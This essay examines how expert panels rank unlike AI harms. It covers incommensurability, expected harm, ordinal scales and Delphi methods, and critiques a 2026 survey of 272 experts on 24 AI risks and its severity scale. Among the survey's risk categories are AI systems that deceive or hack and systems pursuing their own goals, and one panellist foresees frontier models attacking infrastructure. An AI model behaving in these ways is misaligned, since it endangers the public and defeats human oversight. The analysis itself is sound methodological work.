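# Ranking unlike AI harms on one scale: how expert panels do it and what the rankings can support

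## What it means to rank harms that share no unit

Comparative risk ranking means ordering different kinds of hazards by seriousness in a single list, usually so that a government, company or funder can decide which to deal with first. Health and environmental agencies have done it for decades. Expert panels now do the same for the harms of artificial intelligence, which have very little in common.

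Some AI harms have no common unit of measurement. Chatbots that people use for company or advice may do slight psychological damage to each of a very large number of users. Software that takes over clerical or programming work may put people out of work. There is also a small chance that an AI system brings about mass death, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The first harm is distress, the second is loss of income and standing, and the third is loss of life, which may never happen.

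An official who deals with several AI harms from one budget has to weigh them against each other. Money spent on research into chatbot dependence can't also be spent on retraining workers or screening orders for synthetic DNA, so any way of dividing the budget gives each harm some weight. Writing the ranking down at least lets other people dispute it.

### No common unit, and no comparison at all

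Incommensurability and incomparability are different problems. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable when no scale with units measures both. Nobody can say how many anxious users equal one lost job, so these harms are incommensurable. Two things are incomparable when no positive relation holds between them. On the traditional view there are only three such relations (better, worse and equal), so two harms are incomparable if neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad.

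It is easy to slide from the one to the other, and Chang warns against it. Things without a common unit can still stand in an order. A million deaths are worse than a million people feeling uneasy for a week, and one needs no unit to see it. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incommensurable" for pairs where neither item is better and they are not equally good. Chang's usage suits rankings better, because it keeps the missing unit apart from the missing order.)

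A comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Two paintings may be comparable in market price but not in beauty. Similarly, job loss may cause more lost income than psychological damage but less suffering. Experts asked only about "severity" must therefore choose the respect themselves, and they may choose different ones.

If harms share no common unit, cost-benefit analysis in money cannot measure them accurately. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but he hinted that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes. Much of risk ranking consists of stipulating such a unit, whether money, years of healthy life or levels of severity.

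Some people instead think that in the mass-death case, enough deaths outrank any number of lost jobs. Philosophers call this discontinuity and have sometimes classed it as a form of incommensurability. But it makes ranking easier, because anyone who accepts it knows which of the two harms to rank higher.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some pairs really do escape "better", "worse" and "equal" is one that Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz had used it in the 1980s with a choice between two careers, one in law and one as a clarinettist. It has four steps:

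1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B.

The argument also applies to harms. Suppose one AI product puts 200,000 people permanently out of work, and another leaves two million users with mild but lasting anxiety. Someone who has thought hard about both may judge that neither is worse. If the first product instead put 199,900 people permanently out of work, its harm would plainly be smaller. If the original two harms were equally bad, this smaller harm would have to be less bad than the anxiety, but few people would conclude that just because 100 fewer people lost their jobs.

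An obvious objection is that one of the two harms may be worse and the judge cannot tell which. Much of the difficulty with real AI harms is of this kind, since nobody knows how many jobs will be lost. But the example fixes the numbers, so the judge would have to be ignorant of the value of outcomes already described in full. Chang replies with a case close to that of an expert panel. An appointments committee reads everything two philosophers have written, consults widely, deliberates calmly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Its members do not report uncertainty, because they think they have positive evidence that neither is ahead. The reply hardly settles the matter, but anyone who insists on ignorance now has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

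### Three readings, and what each does to a ranked list

Raz concluded that such pairs are incomparable. He took it as the "mark of incommensurability", a word he used interchangeably with incomparability, when a small improvement fails to tip the balance, as Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). On this reading, an expert who declines to rank the anxiety above or below the job losses has made no error, and an answer given under pressure is made up. An honest ranking would then be partial, ordering some pairs and leaving others unranked, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency once kept four separate lists of environmental problems.

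Chang thinks a fourth relation can hold, which she calls being "on a par". Her case for it starts from Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative than the other, but they are not equally creative either. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to one who is very bad. Mozart is clearly more creative than that last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this at each step back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Similar reasoning by small steps can seem to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang spends a good part of the article arguing that her argument is not of that type, but several philosophers remain unconvinced.

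If Chang is right, the job losses and the anxiety can be compared, and an official may be justified in ranking either first. The two would be on a par rather than tied, because a small improvement to one would break a tie but not parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer the first and equally reasonable to prefer the second. Two panel experts who ranked the same harms in opposite orders could then both be reasonable, and averaging their answers would not bring anyone closer to a correct order.

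John Broome, in the opening chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, attributes the whole phenomenon to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, just as "redder than" does when some purples are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not. Broome analyses a vague word as a bundle of precise ones, called its sharpenings, and a comparison is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. He once based this view largely on a "collapsing principle", roughly that if X is definitely not redder than Y, while Y is not definitely not redder than X, then Y is definitely redder. He now accepts Luke Elson's counterexample to the principle and relies more on other considerations, including that vagueness comes in degrees, as hard comparisons seem to.

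Broome's reading is the most convenient of the three for someone drawing up a ranking. Each sharpening of "worse" yields a complete list, so the anxiety has a place on every list, sometimes above the job losses and sometimes below. The ranker can try several defensible sharpenings, report as definite any order that holds under all of them, and give a range of places for harms whose position varies.

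On any of the readings, a single column of scores carries too much information. Suppose it includes 200,000 lost jobs, 199,900 lost jobs and the anxiety. Any score for the anxiety must be greater than, less than or equal to each of the other two, which implies a definite comparison that the careful judge did not make. Andersson and Herlitz make the general point that if incommensurability exists, real numbers cannot accurately represent values.

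An official can still make a justified choice when harms are incomparable. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if it is not worse than any alternative, which is a weaker demand than being at least as good as all of them. But choices that each meet this demand can still lead to a loss when made in sequence. Suppose a regulator gives up a programme that prevents the 200,000 job losses for one that prevents the anxiety, and later gives that up for one that prevents 199,900 job losses. Neither swap was for something worse, but the regulator ends up preventing 100 fewer job losses than at the start. The regulator could avoid this by writing down a ranking beforehand and keeping to it, even if nothing about the harms determined that ranking.

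### Harms that may not happen

Ranking a small chance of mass death requires considering probability as well as damage. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Adding up the probabilities in order, from the most damaging scenario to the least, produces a curve that shows the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, what the time horizon is, because a probability means little without one.

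Expected harm compresses the curve into one number. One multiplies the probability of each scenario by its severity and adds up the products:

expected harm = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + … + pₙ × dₙ

A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills ten million people has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 1,000 people every year. The first is a tail risk, a small probability of an extremely large harm, and most centuries would pass without a death from it. Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it treats such hazards as equal, and write that a single number is "not a big enough concept". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts expected harm as useful to someone who cares about average losses, but insufficient for anyone who gives the extremes more weight. Whether the two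 hazards deserve the same rank therefore depends on attitudes to risk and can't be settled by estimating probabilities.

The formula also assumes that every d is in the same unit. Engineers often convert material damage, injuries and deaths into money, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Kaplan and Garrick offer the alternative of recording damage as a vector, with separate entries for lives and property. The vector preserves both amounts, but it can't rank two hazards when one kills more people and the other destroys more property. Somebody still has to decide how much property counts as one life, and incommensurable harms lack such an exchange rate.

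### Scales and the arithmetic they allow

Many panels rate harms on a severity scale instead of in money. The scale is an ordered set of levels, from negligible to catastrophic, that covers every kind of harm. How the numbers can be used depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). It includes a nominal type, in which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.

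| Scale | Example | What the numbers carry | Arithmetic it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Order only | Medians, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Order and the size of gaps; zero is a convention | Also differences, means, standard deviations |
| Ratio | Length, number of deaths | Order, gaps and a true zero | Also ratios, such as "twice as many" |

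A ranking based on an ordinal scale should stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. Suppose three experts use levels 1 to 5. They all rate job loss at 3, and they rate psychological damage at 2, 2 and 4. The means are 3 and about 2.7, so job loss ranks higher. If the levels are instead numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, to treat each as ten times as bad as the one below, job loss has a mean of 100 and psychological damage a mean of 340. The order has flipped, though no expert has changed an answer. Job loss has the higher median under both numberings.

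Calculating expected harm also requires a severity scale with a zero that means no harm and a known distance from that zero to each level. Without these, severity can't be multiplied by probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a "level 5" harm can't be treated as half a level.

Stevens accepted the use of means on ordinal data, granting that they often lead to fruitful results, but he said they go wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his typology of measurement scales since it appeared, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide in designing statistical software. Checking a ranking doesn't require settling this dispute. If another reasonable numbering of the levels reverses two harms, their original order came from the numbering.

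### Why ask experts, and how a Delphi study runs

Insurers can rank fires and floods from records, but there are no records of AI-assisted pandemics, and the past may be a poor guide to job losses. When statistics are missing, analysts use probabilities that express degrees of belief, which they collect from people who know the parts of the problem. Doing this by a fixed procedure is called expert elicitation. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial" because experts differ in competence, some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some skew their estimates towards the decision they want. She would confine experts to matters on which they have real experience and keep preferences out of the estimate of risk. A ranking of unlike harms cannot fully follow this advice, because it requires judgments such as how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. An epidemiologist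 knows more than other people about how a pathogen spreads, but has no special knowledge of how to make that comparison.

A Delphi study collects expert judgements over several anonymous rounds. The organisers send every expert the same questions to answer separately, then return a summary of the answers, typically the median and the spread, along with the reasons people gave. Experts may then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The rounds are anonymous so that experts respond to arguments rather than to famous or forceful colleagues. An MIT-led team used this method in 2026, when 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks. Experts may end up agreeing because they have shared evidence or only because they have drifted towards the middle, and the final numbers look the same in both cases.

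### Four choices in every ranking

Anyone who builds a ranking has to make four choices before the experts answer. Each choice can produce a ranking artefact, which is a feature of the result that comes from the method rather than the harms.

The organisers choose the categories of harm before anyone ranks them, and that choice can affect the ranking. If they split psychological damage into dependence, depression and self-harm, three smaller entries replace one large one, and all three may rank lower. Kaplan and Garrick ask for categories that do not overlap, and suggest an extra one, with its own probability, for anything nobody has thought of.

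The severity scale sets the exchange rates between different kinds of harm. Each level needs an anchor, meaning an example or threshold that defines it. If the same level begins at 1,000 deaths and at a million lost jobs, the organisers have made one death equal to 1,000 lost jobs at that threshold, whether or not anybody on the panel would agree.

Experts' answers measure different things depending on how the question is asked. It may ask them to give a probability for each level of severity, name the most likely outcome, or pick their five greatest worries. An expert who sees a 2 per cent chance of mass death will leave it out if asked for the most likely outcome. The time horizon also matters, since a harm that is unlikely over two years may be probable over twenty.

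The aggregation rule combines many answers into one. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and the other puts it at 10 per cent. The median is 0.01 per cent. The mean is about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the one high estimate.

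## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks: the 2026 Delphi study

In late 2025 researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reported that three risks shared the highest severity score: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. In answers to separate questions, the panel rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible for addressing them.

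### The panel

To recruit experts, the researchers emailed people on a list built from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes. Of the 826 people invited that way, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, so up to 109 of the 272 participants came through the form or the networks.

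Participants needed either two years in a relevant job (for instance, at an AI lab, think tank or government AI agency) or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Nearly all of them (269) met the first condition, and 228 met both. About two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine people worked at a frontier AI company and only twelve in government. About 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, and 68 per cent were men.

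Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general, and that their panellists are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They wanted specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but according to the paper it had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Many panellists are among the 188 co-authors, although their individual answers stayed anonymous.

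The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds the experts saw one another's written reasons and histograms of the panel's answers. Each new form already contained the expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds.

### The list of risks

The 24 categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database compiled from existing lists of AI risks. It had 23 categories at first. The version the panel used sorts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from toxic content and loss of privacy to unemployment and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues left one of the 24, the welfare of AI systems, out of their main charts because it fitted the survey badly. The severity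 scale had no entry for harm to an AI system, and several experts wrote that their low ratings reflected confusion about the question.

The team wanted mutually exclusive categories, but the highest-ranked ones overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, hack or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, as the team acknowledges, so the same imagined deaths can raise the rankings of both.

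"Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and states to release AI systems before they are safe. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert who expects a race between developers to end in a biological attack could reasonably count that attack under all three headings. The listed risks are therefore hard to treat as separate problems competing for money, because spending to reduce one would often reduce another.

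### Dividing 100 points

For each risk, the researchers asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. Each expert divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it by the kind that reached the highest level. MIT FutureTech gives the question's wording on its results site.

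Everyone answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

The researchers draw two numbers from the answers. The probability of catastrophe is the average share of points on the top level. The mean severity numbers the levels from 1 to 5, as if they were evenly spaced, and weights each by its share of the points:

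mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 per cent on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. With these levels scored from 1 to 5, its mean severity is 2.55.

The wording left open what counts as harm "from" AI. One panellist asked whether to estimate the total harm or only the difference from a world without the AI system, and gave the example of a formula for kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients. Some of those patients miss out on transplants and die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, as it might be, the formula has caused fewer deaths than it seems.

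When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a reader called Vasco Grilo made a similar point. He wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If not, AI might be associated with these risks without increasing them. The ambiguity affects some risks much more than others. Fraud and inequality would exist without AI, so an expert who counts every fraud that involves AI will give a higher figure than one who counts only the extra fraud AI causes. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, the two ways of counting give nearly the same figure.

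### The results

The table shows the five risks that Saeri and colleagues rank highest under business as usual, and how many people claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
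| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2030. The researchers did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against calculating it from these figures because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The overlapping categories are another reason not to do so. If the 18 risks were independent and had a probability of 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent.

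With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent or more for every risk and above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and power centralisation (11 per cent).

The largest falls were among risks that started high. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each dropped by about ten percentage points, weapons and cyberattacks by nine, and AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) by eight. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce or that work on them has already begun, or that the risks may have had further to fall. They say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with this study design.

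One comparison does suggest that the size of the drop depends on more than the starting figure. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm as 17 per cent, almost the same as for competitive dynamics. With mitigations, environmental harm fell only to 12 per cent, while competitive dynamics fell to 7. The panellists' comments fit this, with one expecting large data centres and models to keep consuming energy whatever anyone does. However, the environmental figure comes from very few people.

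The drop itself is easier to trust than a difference between two risks, because the same people answered for both scenarios and a generally gloomy expert was gloomy in both. Its size is harder to interpret. Anyone who has just given a number for "business as usual" will expect to give a lower one for "mitigations". The researchers kept the definition short to avoid anchoring people to a figure such as a percentage of GDP, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that people do not economise on nuclear safety in that way. The 12 per cent is therefore an average over many different imagined programmes. The survey did not cover how well particular measures work or what they cost.

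### Different people rated different risks

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, about eight of the 24 on average. Panel sizes ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The published ranking therefore compares averages from different panels.

If experts rate only the risks they claim expertise in, two equally bad risks can get different scores. Suppose half of all experts are optimists, who would give either risk a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and half are pessimists, who would give either 25 per cent. If everybody rated both risks, each would average 15 per cent. But if 40 pessimists and 10 optimists claim expertise in the first risk, and 10 pessimists and 40 optimists in the second, the first averages 21 per cent and the second 9. That gap is wider than the study's actual gap between dangerous capabilities and false information.

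Nobody knows whether the real panels differed this much, but there is some reason to expect a difference, since people often choose a field because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about their own areas. They defend the design by arguing that judging a technical risk requires knowledge of it, and that a longer survey would have asked too much of busy people. Both points are fair, and a panel of 272 people guessing about fields they do not know would have its own problems.

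One correction is to compare two risks using only the people who rated both. In the example above, each of those people would have given the two risks the same figure, and the false difference would vanish. The difficulty is numbers. If experts had picked their fields independently of each other, only about ten would have rated both environmental harm and weapons, against about 55 for dangerous capabilities and misalignment. A statistical model can make use of everyone at once:

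rating = severity of the risk + leaning of the expert + error

With about eight ratings from each person, the model can estimate how gloomy someone is and subtract it. But it assumes that people lean the same way on every risk. If specialists are especially alarmed by their specialism, the model will count the alarm as severity, and these data offer no way to check, because nobody rated the severity of risks outside their own fields. (All 272 people did choose their top three concerns from the full list, but that is a different question.)

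Another approach is to use anchoring vignettes, which are short fictional cases that every expert places on the scale. One might describe an AI-written virus that closes a city's hospitals for a week and leads to 40 deaths. If one expert calls this "substantial" and another "severe", the organisers learn that the two use the levels differently and can adjust the experts' other answers. This works only if everyone understands the case in the same way and each expert rates real risks by the standard they applied to the case. It would also address only half of the experts' task in this study, because a vignette can show where an expert draws the line between levels but not whether their 20 per cent chance of crossing that line is too high.

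Small panels also make a ranking fragile. Environmental harm stays above 10 per cent after mitigation, with an average estimate of 12 per cent from 34 people. If a single panellist changed their estimate from 70 per cent to almost zero, the average would fall by about two points, to 10 per cent. With 163 raters, the same drop would take nearly five such changes.

### Drift towards equal shares

Dividing 100 points among listed options produces a known bias. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that when people assign probabilities to a set of categories, their answers are biased towards equal shares. They called this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. They proposed that people start with equal shares and adjust too little. People who knew more about a subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis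 showed some.

With five levels, an equal share is 20 per cent. The two highest probabilities of catastrophe in the study are 21.5 and 21.0 per cent. This may be a coincidence, but the drift could have large effects at the low end. Suppose that an expert's answer is three-quarters real belief and one-quarter equal shares:

answer = 0.75 × belief + 0.25 × 20%

An expert who believes a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance would then write 6.5 per cent, and one who believes it has a 0.1 per cent chance would write just over 5 per cent. The weight of a quarter is only an illustration, but at that weight every risk would get at least 5 per cent, however unlikely the experts thought it was. So the finding that all 24 risks still have a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe after mitigation is weaker evidence than it looks.

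This pull affects the order of the risks less than the percentages. If it were equally strong for every risk, it would shrink the differences between them without changing their order. But people drift more when they know less, so the pull may be stronger for a new kind of risk with no track record than for a familiar one such as fraud. If experts privately gave both the same small chance of catastrophe, the unfamiliar risk would then rank higher.

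The panel spread its points unevenly. Equal shares would put 20 per cent on each of the five levels and give a mean severity of 3. The top five risks all score above 3.4, and false information has only 12.8 per cent on the top level. Some experts also described very uneven answers in their written comments. One put 70 points on substantial harm from discrimination and 30 on severe harm. Another gave only 0.1 per cent each to negligible and minor harm from disinformation, because AI-assisted operations in the war in Ukraine had already led to deaths.

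Saeri and colleagues have placed their data in a public archive, the Open Science Framework, under the code pj2qr. Averages reveal little about the drift, because an average of 20 per cent can come from everyone writing 20 or from a fifth of the panel writing 100 and the rest writing zero. Individual answers can distinguish these cases and show how many people stayed near equal shares, but not whether a person who wrote 20 meant it. Every expert saw the same five levels, so we don't know what they would have written with four or six.

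To test this, the organisers could split the panel at random and give half of it a scale on which "catastrophic" is divided in two, say at 100 million deaths. If that half put more points on the two top levels combined than the other half put on the single top level, the difference would come from the format. A yes-or-no question about catastrophe would not avoid the problem, because splitting the points evenly between two answers would put 50 per cent on catastrophe.

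The paper describes its figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and says that biases or framing effects may have influenced them. It also reports that the panel's judgments agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is some evidence against very large errors, but a bias that raised an estimate from 2 per cent to 6.5 per cent would still fall within that tenfold margin.

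### Does the order of the top five mean anything?

The five highest mean scores run from 3.44 to 3.49. If every expert moved five of their 100 points from "substantial" to "severe" for the fifth-ranked risk, its mean score would rise by 0.05, which is the whole gap between fifth place and first. Many people answer in multiples of five or ten. One panellist noticed that their own figures differed by about five points between the two scenarios, and wondered how much bias lay behind such a round number.

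Differences this small could also come from chance in who joined the panel. If individual experts' scores typically differ from the panel's average by 0.7, a figure chosen here for illustration, then the average of 80 experts has a standard error of about 0.08, which is more than the gap between first and fifth. The order of these five risks by mean severity therefore gives almost no information, and the top three are tied to two decimal places.

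The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new panels at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average moves. All five intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between their averages is too large to be explained by chance. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 percentage points. If the two panels are treated as separate samples, the published intervals imply a margin of about 6.6 points either way, so the gap is probably not just due to which experts happened to be chosen. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is 4.9 points with a margin of 6.8, and could easily be due to chance. Dangerous capabilities and weapons barely differ. None of these margins accounts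 for the specialists' alarm or the drift towards equal shares, because both would affect every redrawn panel in the same way.

Ranking by the probability of catastrophe also changes the list. Weapons and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the probability of catastrophe is over four percentage points higher for weapons. Power centralisation moves ahead of competitive dynamics. False information drops from fifth to eighth at best, behind environmental harm and misalignment (about 17 per cent each) and governance failure, the inability of regulation to keep up with AI (14 per cent). Slattery described the results modestly to Burnham, as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now", a claim that doesn't depend on the order of the leading risks.

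The averages also don't show how far apart the experts were. For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus partly by checking whether at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median. They set no such test for severity, because it suits single ratings and the experts rated severity by spreading points across levels of harm. They disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, where there is no history to estimate from, than about a risk such as cybercrime. After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, they were still divided on misalignment, with comments ranging from the view that no AI yet forms goals of its own to the expectation that, by 2030, frontier models could mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure.

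## What the study's severity scale treats as equal

If two panellists each gave a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, one may have imagined a pandemic and the other a few years of online fraud, since both could reach the top of the severity scale. The scale, which MIT FutureTech reproduces in full, has five levels, each defined for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment (discrimination), human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table shows the definitions for three of them.

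| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions |
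| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

Every harm in a row gets the same score, so each row equates different kinds of harm. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a loss of $100 million. To show how hard such judgments are, Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. Their scale implies an answer between one and 99. They also suspect that some anchors on the same level differ widely in severity. They write that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to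 one million.

The scale rates a risk only by the kind of harm that reaches the highest level, so lesser harms of other kinds add nothing. An AI risk that would kill 900,000 people, cost $9 billion and end democracy in one country would be rated "severe", while one that would cost $100 billion and kill nobody would be rated "catastrophic". Because a risk has to reach the top level in only one of ten kinds of harm, the kind with the easiest threshold has the most influence.

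Some experts seem not to have followed the rule. One panellist rated disinformation using the democratic norms column because it seemed the most relevant, though another column might have reached a higher level. Saeri and colleagues accept that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. If so, the published average for a risk combines probabilities of different events.

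The scale comes from earlier work that did not compare unlike harms. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) proposed the categories and left severity to future research. It came out of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, after a project that annotated about 100 reported AI incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that added severity levels so a language model could score reports in a public database of AI incidents. The tool scored each incident separately in each category, and Mylius wrote that the levels "do not assert equivalence" across categories. But when experts have to give a single score for all ten categories, a level 4 in one counts the same as a level 4 in any other.

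### The price of a death

Dividing the money at a threshold by the deaths at the same threshold gives the price that the scale implies for a death.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

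The price per death falls steeply within "severe" because that level covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of money. It then rises tenfold at the border with "catastrophic".

Government economists also put money values on deaths, and theirs are much higher. Their usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risks of dying that add up to one fewer expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain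 death.

For 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values each death at $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million. The central HHS figure is 141 times the value per death that the severity scale implies at the threshold of catastrophe, and 1,410 times the value it implies at the top of "severe". At $14.1 million each, a million deaths come to $14.1 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion equals about 7,100 deaths.

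The American value of a statistical life may not suit a catastrophe that could happen anywhere. HHS assumes that this value rises in proportion to income over time. If it also varied in proportion to income between countries, it would be about $1.4 million in a country with a tenth of American income, which is still 14 times the scale's $100,000.

The official figures also come from small risks. According to the EPA, its regulations typically lower people's risk of dying by up to one in 1,000 a year. A million deaths spread evenly over the world's population would be within that range, at about one in 8,000 per person. A plague that killed half of one city would be far outside it, and someone who thinks mass death is worse than the sum of its deaths would want a higher value still. Agencies also don't apply these values everywhere. The research institute Resources for the Future criticises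 the EPA for leaving money values for health benefits out of its analysis of air pollution rules, in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

A panel that accepted the HHS figure could change either threshold for catastrophe, which could reorder the risks. It could raise the financial threshold to about $14 trillion, which would take most fraud and job losses out of the top level, or lower the threshold for deaths to about 7,100, which would bring in many attacks and accidents that now count as severe.

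The anchors for catastrophe differ widely when converted to deaths. The financial anchor equals about 7,100 deaths at the HHS value, and the physical anchor is a million deaths. If Saeri and colleagues' guess is right, permanent authoritarian rule equals 100 million deaths, about 14,000 times the financial anchor.

The financial anchor's description also does not match its dollar figure. The scale describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", but the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual output. An expert who went by the description would have needed a far larger loss before calling it catastrophic than one who went by the dollar figure.

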